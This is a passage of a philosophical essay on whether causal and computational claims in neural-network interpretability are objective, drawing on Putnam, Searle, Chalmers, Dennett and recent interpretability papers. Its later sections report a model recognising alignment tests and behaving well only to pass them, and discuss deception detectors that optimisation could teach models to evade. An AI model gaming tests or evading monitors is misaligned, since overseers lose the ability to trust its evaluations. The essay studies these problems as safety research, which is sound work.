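Kästner and Crook illustrate the limits of existing methods with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers could make CLIP classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this, and a method that only highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers explained the mistake when they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing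 and to its written name. As Kästner and Crook present it, this finding is evidence about what makes the neurons fire. To confirm that the neurons cause the mistake, a researcher would also need to suppress them and check whether CLIP then recognises the apple.

Their realism is limited, because they make opacity partly relative to the observer. They say that a system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour and also matter to that person's goals. Relevance therefore depends on who is asking, even though which patterns sustain the behaviour depends on the network. A regulator and an engineer could disagree about whether a network is opaque even if they agree about everything inside it.

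### A workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claim that Claude has a set of internal representations that plays a role similar to that of the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and a person becomes able to report information and reason with it when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

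They find these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. If *h*ₗ,ₜ is the running list of numbers at layer *l* and position *t* in the text, the lens for that layer is the average

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final,ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ]

Each derivative measures how a tiny change to the list at that point would alter the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one (*t*′ ≥ *t*). Averaging these derivatives over a thousand prompts, then combining the result with the model's usual way of turning the final list into word scores, gives a direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. Adding some of the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" at some point. Activations made up of only a few such directions, typically no more than 25, belong to what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

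Because of how they are constructed, these directions should relate to the model's output. More surprisingly, they also affect reasoning that the model never writes out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the experimenters swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in its activations and changed nothing else, it answered 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

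Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other parts of the network carried the same information just as effectively. For 90 prompts, they found the model's representation of the unspoken intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also stopped it from altering the relevant J-space directions later in the network.

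The J-space seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. Experimenters gave the model a passage in Spanish, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read a question about the passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The experimenters also ablated the 1% of attention heads that seemed best suited to carrying J-space content between positions. The rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

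These interventions are good evidence that a small part of the model's activity has an outsized effect on its reports and on some of its reasoning. A realist can also point to an experiment whose main measurement did not rely on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's activations changed fairly smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they settled close to one country or the other. Measurements made with the lens place the start of the workspace at about the same depth. This agreement between two different methods makes it less likely that either one created the boundary.

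Calling the J-space a "global workspace" is a further, interpretive step. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the separate, self-contained processors that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. The broadcasting they observe happens in a single pass through the layers, whereas in the brain it is thought to depend on signals that loop back. They also take no position on subjective experience. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article that repeats a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that the results neither demonstrate such experience nor rule it out.

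Gurnee and colleagues distinguish flexible from automatic processing, and suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. That definition would make "the J-space is not needed for automatic tasks" true whatever the experiments had found. The claim is informative only if researchers can tell in advance which tasks are automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues say this is not yet possible for an arbitrary task.

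### What fixes the variables

Workspace theory also influenced which experiments Anthropic ran. Gurnee and colleagues took their list of properties to test from accounts of conscious access in humans. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, add in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. This doesn't cast doubt on the measurements, because using a theory to choose what to test doesn't determine the results.

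The choice of variables also affects what the answers are about. The lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept such as "prompt injection", which takes two tokens to write. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words, the intended answers appeared less often than when they swapped countries. They could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them inside it along directions that match no single token. The lens also has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so the same activation can break down into them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues pick a breakdown that uses few directions, and they describe the exact limit on how many as "somewhat arbitrary".

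Suppose a small network's output is *y* = *a*₁ + *a*₂, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations of two neurons. If we describe the network by those two activations, raising *a*₁ by 1 while holding *a*₂ fixed raises the output by 1. But we could describe it just as completely by *a*₁ and the total, *s* = *a*₁ + *a*₂. Raising *a*₁ by 1 while holding *s* fixed means lowering *a*₂ by 1, and the output stays the same. So whether the first neuron has an effect of its own on the output depends on which description we use.

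The realist can say that both results are facts, regardless of anyone's opinion. She will probably add that the neurons are the better variables because the network calculates *a*₁ and *a*₂ separately, while *s* is only their sum. That reply works only if some variables are more natural than others, and Woodward's definition of an intervention does not specify which ones.

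## The view that the observer supplies the computation or the cause

If nothing in a network makes one set of variables more natural than another, an interpreter may supply not only the question but also the algorithm she claims to find, or even the causal relation between an attention head and the network's answer. Philosophers' arguments for the first possibility concern what it takes to run a program, and their arguments for the second concern what it takes to act. The two sets of arguments are independent, so an interpreter could accept one and reject the other.

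### A rock that runs a program

The argument about programs comes from an appendix to Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) quotes it at length and tries to refute it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. A simple one alternates forever between two states, A and B. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object open to its surroundings, such as a rock, runs every automaton of this kind.

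Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argued that its total physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it a little. We can therefore call everything the rock goes through in the first minute *s*₁, everything in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Now let *a* be the state of being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and let *b* be the state of being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock has done what the automaton does. Grouping the same seven states differently turns it into a traffic light:

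| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |

Chalmers doesn't object that *a* is not a natural state, although it lumps together four conditions that have nothing else in common. He doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. A realist who prefers two neurons' activations to their sum because the activations are more natural needs a similar line.

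Unlike the rock, a language model takes inputs and produces outputs. Putnam accepted that an object cannot run a program with inputs and outputs unless its outputs are right. For these programs he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour runs every automaton with that behaviour. This claim is more worrying for interpretability because, if Putnam was right, a machine that multiplies correctly runs both the repeated-addition program and the logarithm program, and nobody could discover which one it is really using.

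### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation, which might require causal relations among the program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program, but his main argument would still apply under that definition.

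Searle writes that "computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". Unlike having a certain mass, being a 1 is not a physical property. People classify carburettors by the physical effects they produce, which restricts what they can be made of. But they classify an object as a computer if they can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Those states may be voltages or the positions of cogs, and one author whom Searle quotes suggests using pigeons trained to peck.

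Searle allows that someone might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matches the steps of a text-editing program. He compares this to finding a natural object shaped like a chair, which functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Similarly, events in the brain may have the structure of a program, but they count as a computation only for someone who interprets them that way.

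Searle also thinks that programs explain less than they seem to, because a program has no causal powers beyond those of the material that runs it. Biologists explained how a frog's eye detects moving edges by describing the responses of its nerve fibres, and nobody objected that they still had to find the frog's program. If Searle is right, saying that an attention head "looks up" the word "drawer" adds nothing to an account of what the head physically does.

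People make two such assignments with a language model. Engineers treat certain voltages in a chip as numbers, and interpretability researchers then treat certain numbers as a step in an algorithm, such as finding an earlier word. Searle's argument applies to both assignments, but everyone who studies the model accepts the first, so disputes about circuits concern the second.

### What the rock lacks

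Chalmers replies that the rock merely happens to pass through the right states. On his account, a physical system implements an automaton without inputs only if there is a mapping *f* from the system's states onto all of the automaton's states such that, for every rule P → Q,

if the system were in any state *p* with *f*(*p*) = P, this would cause it to enter a state *q* with *f*(*q*) = Q.

The rock fails this test in two ways, because the mapping captures only a trace, the sequence of states on a single run. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is not in the table, so nothing ensures that *b* follows *a*. Second, the automaton may have rules that a particular run never uses. Suppose the traffic light has a rule that "fault" leads to "flashing amber". No fault occurs between 12:00 and 12:07, so Putnam's construction gives the rock no state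 that stands for one, and we have no reason to think that any state we picked would lead to flashing amber.

Chalmers then shows that requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we let the clock's successive states stand for green, amber, red and so on, and when it is at 2, we let them stand for "fault" followed by "flashing amber". Every rule now holds reliably, including those the object never uses. By this method, any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

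A clock can't implement an automaton that responds to inputs, because the clock would do the same thing whatever the input. But an object can if it has a dial and keeps a record of every input it receives, because we can map each possible record to whatever state the automaton would have reached by that point. Chalmers imagines a machine that outputs 0 for every number. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it would also implement a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. He finds this result counterintuitive but doesn't see how to avoid it for automata of this kind. Putnam's more modest claim therefore still holds for any system that has a dial and records its inputs.

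Chalmers solves this by requiring separate parts. The state of his combinatorial state automaton is a list of values, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], and its rules specify how each next value depends on the current values and the input. To implement it, a physical system must have a distinct region for each entry in the list, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including those the system never reaches on its own.

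This stops the trick with the records. Suppose a system has three parts and each keeps its own record of the inputs. If we combine the first part from one run with the other two from another, the first part will just add the next input to its own record. But the automaton's rules will usually require its next value to depend on the other two parts. The system could get around this if every part copied the contents of all three parts at each step, but it would then triple in size each time. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that this impossibly large system would satisfy his conditions. He thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

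Some philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, aims to show only that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited period. He is concerned with minds, where the doubt is easier to understand. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's question about blocking a connection in a currently idle part of the system. The block changes what would have happened in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it could change what the system is experiencing now. This puzzle doesn't carry over to interpretability, because the claim that a head controls an answer is a claim about what would have happened if the head's output had been different.

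### Why a network is unlike a wall

Activation patching performs the kind of recombination Chalmers requires. When a researcher patches a head's output from the "drawer" run into the "cupboard" run, she may create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce, but she can still check what the model does with it.

Nobody knows how to run a comparable test on Searle's wall. An experimenter would have to put the molecules into the state that stands for a different keystroke and then check whether they behaved as WordStar would. But a mapping based on what the wall actually did doesn't specify such a state. Geiger and colleagues point out that with artificial networks, the only limit on what researchers can observe and change is the computing power their tools need.

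A network's own calculations meet the other requirements almost automatically. The weights determine what each layer would do with any list of numbers, whether or not a prompt has ever produced that list. Each neuron has its own activation, which a researcher can change without changing the others in the same layer. But a chip may store one neuron's activation in different places at different times, which conflicts with the requirement that each part have a distinct region. Chalmers discusses the same problem in ordinary computers that move data around in memory. He suggests that the hardware implements a more complicated automaton, whose relation to the simpler one is purely mathematical.

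It is much less clear that the network also implements "find the earlier word, then copy it". Someone has to map groups of activations onto those steps, and the mapping may fail when those activations are patched. The requirement of distinct regions is harder to meet here, because interpreters often identify a step with a direction in activation space, and many directions may involve the same neurons. Chalmers is willing to consider a weaker requirement, but he shows that we can't drop it altogether. If any way of dividing up a system's states were allowed, an object that implemented a simple automaton would also count as implementing a corresponding one with many interacting parts. A 2025 theorem that allows similar freedom in the mapping revives Putnam's worry for networks.

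Even strict conditions on implementation may let a system implement several automata. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that observers choose which description to use. He calls computation observer-relative only in this weak sense, because choosing a description doesn't make the description true.

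This is a good answer to the example of the wall, but Searle could still defend his comparison with chairs. He could agree that the network's causal structure is there to discover but insist that it becomes a computation only when someone uses it as one. An interpretability researcher can accept this without changing any of her experimental predictions. She would only have to say that the attention head's effects match those of a copying step, rather than that the head copies a word.

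His view that such patterns explain nothing is harder to accept. In the small network that compares faces, two states of the hidden neurons both count as "different expressions", and the rest of the network responds to them in the same way, so exchanging one for the other would not change the answer. We could not learn this from a list of the activations on one run. Describing the pattern therefore gives us causal information, even though the pattern has no causal power beyond that of the neurons.

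### Causation and colour

Menzies and Price's argument concerns the word "controls", so it would matter even if everyone agreed about what computation is. In "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), they compared causation with colour. According to one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. A tomato can meet this condition whatever anyone believes about it, but we can't state the condition without mentioning observers. Menzies and Price thought that, similarly, we can't explain causation without mentioning what a free agent could bring about.

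Bringing something about is a way of causing it, so explaining causation in terms of bringing things about looks circular. Menzies and Price replied by extending their comparison with colour. They argued that a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples of red things, without already having any concept of colour. Everyone also has the experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. A child can learn what "bringing about" means from such cases, and the theory can then use that concept to explain causation. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, clarifies that by "experience" they meant practice, as when a job requires teaching experience and having watched lessons does not count.

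The reply explains how a person could acquire the concept of causation, but not what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. Price concedes that the theory would be circular as an answer to that second question, like requiring bricks to be made from a special kind of brick. He now thinks the theory should instead explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Our ancestors had to be agents to develop causal concepts, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can therefore use causal terms to describe what they did without assuming that they already had the concept of causation. This removes the circularity, but it means giving up the attempt to define causes in terms of agency.

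Causes that no agent could manipulate, such as the movement of continental plates, remain a problem for this view. Menzies and Price held that a model can resemble the plates in non-causal ways, but Woodward objected that a small model may leave out causal processes that matter only at full size.

Price replies that Woodward also believes in causes where nobody will ever intervene, such as inside the sun, and that whatever justifies Woodward in extending causal claims to such places should justify an agency theorist too. That seems right, but it doesn't defend the original definition against Woodward's objection, which was to the attempt to explain causation in non-causal terms. Price no longer attempts this.

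Causes that no one can manipulate are less of a problem in a network, where researchers can overwrite any activation. But an agency theorist still has to say whether the head controlled the answer before anyone knew how to ablate it. Woodward thinks we would need "god-like powers" for our interest in manipulating something to create a causal connection. Menzies and Price could agree that our interest doesn't create it. On their account of colour, sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our present standards when we describe the past. They could likewise say that the head influenced the answer before the first experiment.

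### Causes and foreigners

Price now thinks that causation depends on our perspective more than he and Menzies originally believed. He compares causation with being a foreigner. People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", but each group applies the word to the other. Foreigners are real, and people can be mistaken about who is one, but people with no notion of belonging to a group would have no use for the word.

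According to Price, anyone who is deciding what to do treats some matters as open to her choice and everything else as fixed, and her causal judgements depend on that division. His most extreme example involves agents who experience time in the opposite direction from us and would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. Woodward gives a more ordinary example, in which a patient dies for lack of antibiotics but would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had brought some. We don't usually say that the stranger caused the death, because we don't regard his visit as a serious possibility.

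Two people working with the same language model may treat different parts of it as fixed, and both can be right. A researcher with access to the activations can treat an attention head's output as a variable to set. A customer who can only type prompts has to treat the head as fixed, and may say that the wording of the prompt controls the answer.

### What this means for the head

Suppose a researcher says that a certain head controls the answer "drawer" because it copies the earlier word. If Putnam's claim about inputs and outputs were correct, ablating the head would have the same effect, but the result could not show that the model uses this algorithm rather than another with the same outputs. If Searle is right, she could discover that the head's activity has the structure of a copying step, but it would be her interpretation that the activity is a computation. On Menzies and Price's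 theory, "controls" would mean that changing the head's output is an effective way for an agent to change the answer. On Price's revised view, she has a use for that idea because she is an agent, and a being that could only observe the network would have no use for it.

Even on these views, some attributions are better than others. Searle says that some physical systems are much better suited to computational use than others, which is why people build computers. Suppose the researcher had picked a head that tracks punctuation. She could call its activity "copying", but if she patched its output from the "drawer" run into the "cupboard" run, the model would still output "cupboard". An agency theorist would also have to reject her claim, because no one could change the answer by changing that head.

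## The view that attributions depend on a purpose but can still be wrong

On this view, an interpreter's purposes influence which causal claims she makes about a network, but the network determines whether those claims are true. Several philosophers hold versions of this view but disagree about what the purposes influence. Carl Craver thinks they help determine where a mechanism begins and ends. Angela Potochnik thinks they influence what makes an explanation good. Daniel Dennett thinks they mainly affect which of several real patterns a person chooses to use.

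### Where a mechanism stops

In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), Craver argues that the world contains causes and effects but does not come "prechunked into mechanisms". His main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein on the surface of some neurons. When a chemical signal arrives from another neuron while the receiving neuron is active, the receptor opens a channel that lets calcium in. The calcium helps strengthen the connection between the two neurons. Many neuroscientists think such changes help the brain form maps of places, which an animal uses to find its way.

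Someone who studies spatial memory will therefore treat the receptor as part of a memory mechanism. But researchers have also suggested that it plays a part in chronic pain and Huntington's disease. Craver uses the term "topping-off point" for the highest-level behaviour an investigator wants to explain. It determines which parts and activities count as relevant, and investigators with different topping-off points may divide the same tissue into different parts.

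The head that recovers "drawer" could belong to more than one mechanism in the same way. A linguist might study how the model keeps track of objects in a story, while a security engineer studies why it repeats a password it was instructed to keep secret. If both behaviours depend on copying earlier words, both investigators will find the head, but they will group it with different components.

Craver says that this freedom has limits. Whether the system shows the behaviour, whether a proposed part exists, and whether that part is relevant to the behaviour are all empirical questions. For example, calling a chemical a neurotransmitter describes its job, which is to carry signals from one neuron to another, but textbooks list six kinds of evidence for the claim. Among other things, the sending neuron must contain the chemical and release enough of it, the chemical must have the same effect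 when an experimenter applies it, and something must clear it away afterwards. Some known neurotransmitters fail one of these tests, so the list is not a strict definition. Still, a chemical that failed most of them would not be a neurotransmitter, even if researchers wanted to study it as one.

Craver's view also allows a part to have a function that seems accidental. The noise a heart makes while pumping blood, for example, has a function in the system made up of a patient and a doctor with a stethoscope. A rival theory says that a part's function is whatever natural selection preserved it for, regardless of who is asking. But Huneman, in *Weak Realism in the Etiological Theory of Functions* (2013), argues that evolutionary history only partly settles a trait's function. If an animal's ancestors survived because they could outrun lions, selection favoured running, running at 60 miles per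 hour and escaping from lions, all at once. Huneman concludes that a trait's broad function is objective, while the finer description depends on what the biologist is trying to explain.

Huneman limits his argument to biology, but training resembles selection closely enough for the same problem to arise. Suppose the words worth copying in the training text were nearly always nouns. Training would then have favoured a head that copies only nouns about as much as one that copies any repeated word. An experimenter could find out which of these a head does now by giving the model repeated verbs, but she could not tell from the training history which of them the head is *for*.

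### Good explanations and good divisions

Potochnik's version concerns explanations rather than mechanisms. She holds that whether an explanation is good depends partly on the aims of its audience. A full account of the head's weights might be what an engineer needs to edit the model but useless to a customer who wants to know how to phrase a prompt. That would give the customer no reason to call the account false. Someone can accept her view of good explanations and still be a realist about mechanisms.

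Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. They say researchers should judge a way of dividing up the network by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention", rather than by how well it mirrors the network's real structure.

The comparison that Williams and colleagues draw with the nested mechanisms of biology doesn't support this conclusion. A brain cell fires because ion channels in it open and close, so the two descriptions fit into a single hierarchy, and a realist could accept both. Pluralism threatens realism more when two ways of dividing a network cut across each other, as neurons and sparse autoencoder features do. Even then, a division can support interventions only if it correctly predicts their effects. The usefulness they recommend therefore depends partly on how well a division fits the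 network.

### Patterns and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test without mentioning purposes. His subject is whether beliefs are real, but he begins with six printed panels of 900 dots each. The same program produced every panel by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, which makes a row of black bars. It also corrupted some dots at random, more in some panels than in others.

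Sending someone a panel dot by dot takes 900 bits of information. If most of the dots follow the pattern, a shorter message will do, which describes the bars and then lists the exceptions. Dennett says that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If a fraction *p* of the dots break the pattern, an efficient code can list the exceptions in about

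900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. At 50% it takes 900 bits, as many as recording every dot individually, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett's sixth panel has this much noise, so the bars are no longer in the data, even though the same program produced it and the other panels.

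The test also helps with Putnam's rock. The table that maps the rock's states onto those of a traffic light has to list the rock's state for every minute separately, so it is no shorter than a record of what the rock did, and it predicts nothing about the next minute.

Several real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who sees a pattern of bars and treats everything else as noise, and Brown, who has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise. Both bet on the next dot. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones works faster and can place more bets, so both get rich as long as each allows for the right number of errors. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has the right pattern. The choice depends on how much effort each can put in and "how dangerous errors are". But someone who bet on a pattern that wasn't there would do no better than chance.

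A pattern that passes Dennett's test need not be a cause. For example, a by-product neuron might fire whenever the model recovers an earlier word but not affect the answer. Mentioning the neuron would shorten a record of the model's activity, because a reader could infer the recovery from the firing. To support a causal attribution, we also need data on what happens when someone intervenes on the neuron. Dennett allows a pattern in a person's behaviour to be real without a matching structure in the brain. Similarly, an interpreter who finds such a pattern in a model's answers has not necessarily found a component that produces it.

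### Partial and complete explanations

Interpretability researchers face a choice much like the one between Jones's pattern and Brown's. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to work with the clear structure and to ignore or put bounds on the rest.

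The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble the problems it expects with future ones. In its leading example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough to show that the tests had failed.

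Nanda's team also draws on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reproduce a network's activations more accurately, but it could not say what a given amount of remaining error meant. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

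Usefulness is still not a substitute for truth. The team warns that an idea can be intellectually satisfying without being true, and it uses tasks to detect when researchers are fooling themselves. It would be more impressed by evidence that adding a "test recognition" direction changes how often a model resorts to blackmail than by a feature that looks to a researcher as if it represents test recognition.

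Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares fixing a model without understanding it to fixing a program by toggling settings until it works. The fix may work, but nobody can tell when it will fail. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and he thinks the field is getting closer to them. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao also admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests.

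One reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model undermines the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the reader could not see how Gao's programme differs from the pragmatic one.

Gao's circuits are also relative to a perspective. His group picks a behaviour, sets everything outside the circuit to its average over the entire training text, and checks that the network still produces the behaviour. Another group could pick a different behaviour or average over a narrower set of prompts. Gao and Nanda disagree about how much of the network a claim has to cover before anyone should rely on it, but both expect facts about the network to determine whether the claim is true.

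### How a relative claim can be false

Once an interpreter has specified her question fully, "this head controls the answer" becomes a claim about a number. For the "drawer" example, she might claim that, averaged over a set of prompts in which the earlier word is "drawer",

P("drawer" | prompt, do(*H* = *h*)) − P("drawer" | prompt, do(*H* = *h*′)) > 0.3

where *h* is the head's normal output and *h*′ is its output on a "cupboard" prompt. She chose the prompts, the two outputs and the threshold of 0.3. Researchers dispute which such choices give misleading results, but no choice of hers determines the difference between the two probabilities. If it is 0.02, her claim is false.

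She might try to rescue the claim by changing the question. The head would "control" the answer if she set the threshold at 0.01, or used only the three prompts on which the head mattered most. But that is a different and much weaker claim, and the original is still false, so the middle position does not protect every attribution from refutation. She might keep using the same sentence for both claims, which is a good reason to publish the question before running the experiment.

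Different perspectives also have to agree wherever they describe the same change. In the small network whose output is *a*₁ + *a*₂, the effect of raising *a*₁ depended on whether *a*₂ or the total, *s*, stayed fixed. But these are two different changes, and either set of variables can express both. Raising *a*₁ by 1 while *a*₂ stays fixed is the same as raising both *a*₁ and *s* by 1, and under both descriptions the output rises by 1. If the two descriptions gave different outputs for the same change, at least one of them would be wrong.

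A claim about what a component does can be wrong even when the measured effect is real. Misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 rose when Anthropic subtracted the direction related to tests. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind points out that this might have introduced misalignment instead of uncovering it, if the direction also involved concepts related to misalignment, though the team doubts that this happened. If it did, the claim that "the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests" would be false, or at least unsupported, even though the intervention reliably changed the model's behaviour. A researcher could check this by subtracting the same direction in situations that the model does not take for tests. A similar rise there would suggest that the subtraction itself was causing the bad behaviour.

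### Certifying a model as safe

A company that wants to certify that its model will not deceive users might rely on a detector that reads the model's activations. The detector could be very useful without picking out deception. Nanda's team imagines one that responds only when the model explicitly tells itself to lie. It would do well on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. Real detectors have had a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe classifiers that seemed to read a model's beliefs from its activations, until two philosophers showed that the classifiers had often learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

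More testing of the same sort does not solve this problem. If a detector catches all of 1,000 lies chosen at random from some population, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 1,000 lies from that population, but we learn nothing about other kinds of lies. Using the detector may even make such lies more common, since a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the detector flags nothing may end up with a model whose deception is harder to detect.

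Partial knowledge of a model is more useful for showing that it is unsafe than that it is safe. Anthropic needed only one successful intervention to discredit a score of 0%. Certifying a model as safe means claiming that *no* part of it will produce the forbidden behaviour in the situations the certificate covers, including parts that nobody has studied and backup components that activate only when others fail. The messy rules of thumb that Nanda's team is willing to ignore in other work could matter a great deal for certification.

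In Dennett's example of the bettors, Jones can tolerate a high error rate because he makes many bets and no single loss ruins him. Someone who certifies a powerful model may be making a single bet that she must not lose, so her standard should be higher. Her purpose gives her a reason to demand a more complete description of the network, but it does not make the description she has more accurate.

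Complete circuits would meet her need better, but by Gao's own account nobody has them for a large model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a model. An accurate certificate based on it would state a degree of confidence and the conditions of testing.

The certificate would also have to say what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all conceal information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends him to emergency care instead. A company could reasonably decide that its certificate excludes only the first kind of deception. If the model then turned out to contain a circuit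 of that kind, the certificate would be false, even if the detector behind it had caught every lie in testing.

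## How the choice of intervention and data changes the answer

To claim that an attention head raises the probability of "drawer" by more than 0.3, a researcher has to pick some prompts, a replacement for the head's output and a threshold. For tests of a whole circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices besides the measure of the output. The researcher must decide how finely to divide the network, whether to overwrite a component's output everywhere or only on its way to one later component, what value to write in, and at which positions in the text to write it. She must also decide whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

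These differences matter because reasonable methods often give different answers. The choice of replacement value alone can decide whether a group of neurons seems important.

### Zero or another question's value

Yavuz demonstrates this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of the one in Goodfire's Lion King example. Yavuz asked it ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and measured its preference for the right letter by the margin

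*m* = logit(right letter) − logit(wrong letter)

where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Yavuz then picked 12 neurons from two layers, by measuring or estimating how much zeroing each one would reduce the margin.

Zeroing all 12 at once cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. The effect held after rephrasing, and zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz overwrote them with the values they had taken on other capital questions, the margin moved by about 1% at most. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of only 0.12. Many researchers would conclude from the zeroing results alone that these neurons help the model work out the answer.

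The neurons supply a steady signal that the margin depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to Paris. The signal presumably strengthens whichever letter the rest of the network favours, since a steady signal for the letter A would have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

Both results are true because causal claims are contrastive. They compare what happened with some alternative, stated or not, and Yavuz used two different alternatives. Replacing the neurons' activations with zeros changes the margin a lot, but replacing them with the values from another capital question barely changes it. The neurons therefore help to explain why the model prefers the right letter as strongly as it does, but not why it answers A on one question and B on another. Whether the activations are "steady" also depends on the set of inputs, since questions about something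 other than capitals might change them a lot. In Yavuz's second experiment, which used two-step questions like the one about Scar, substituting values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

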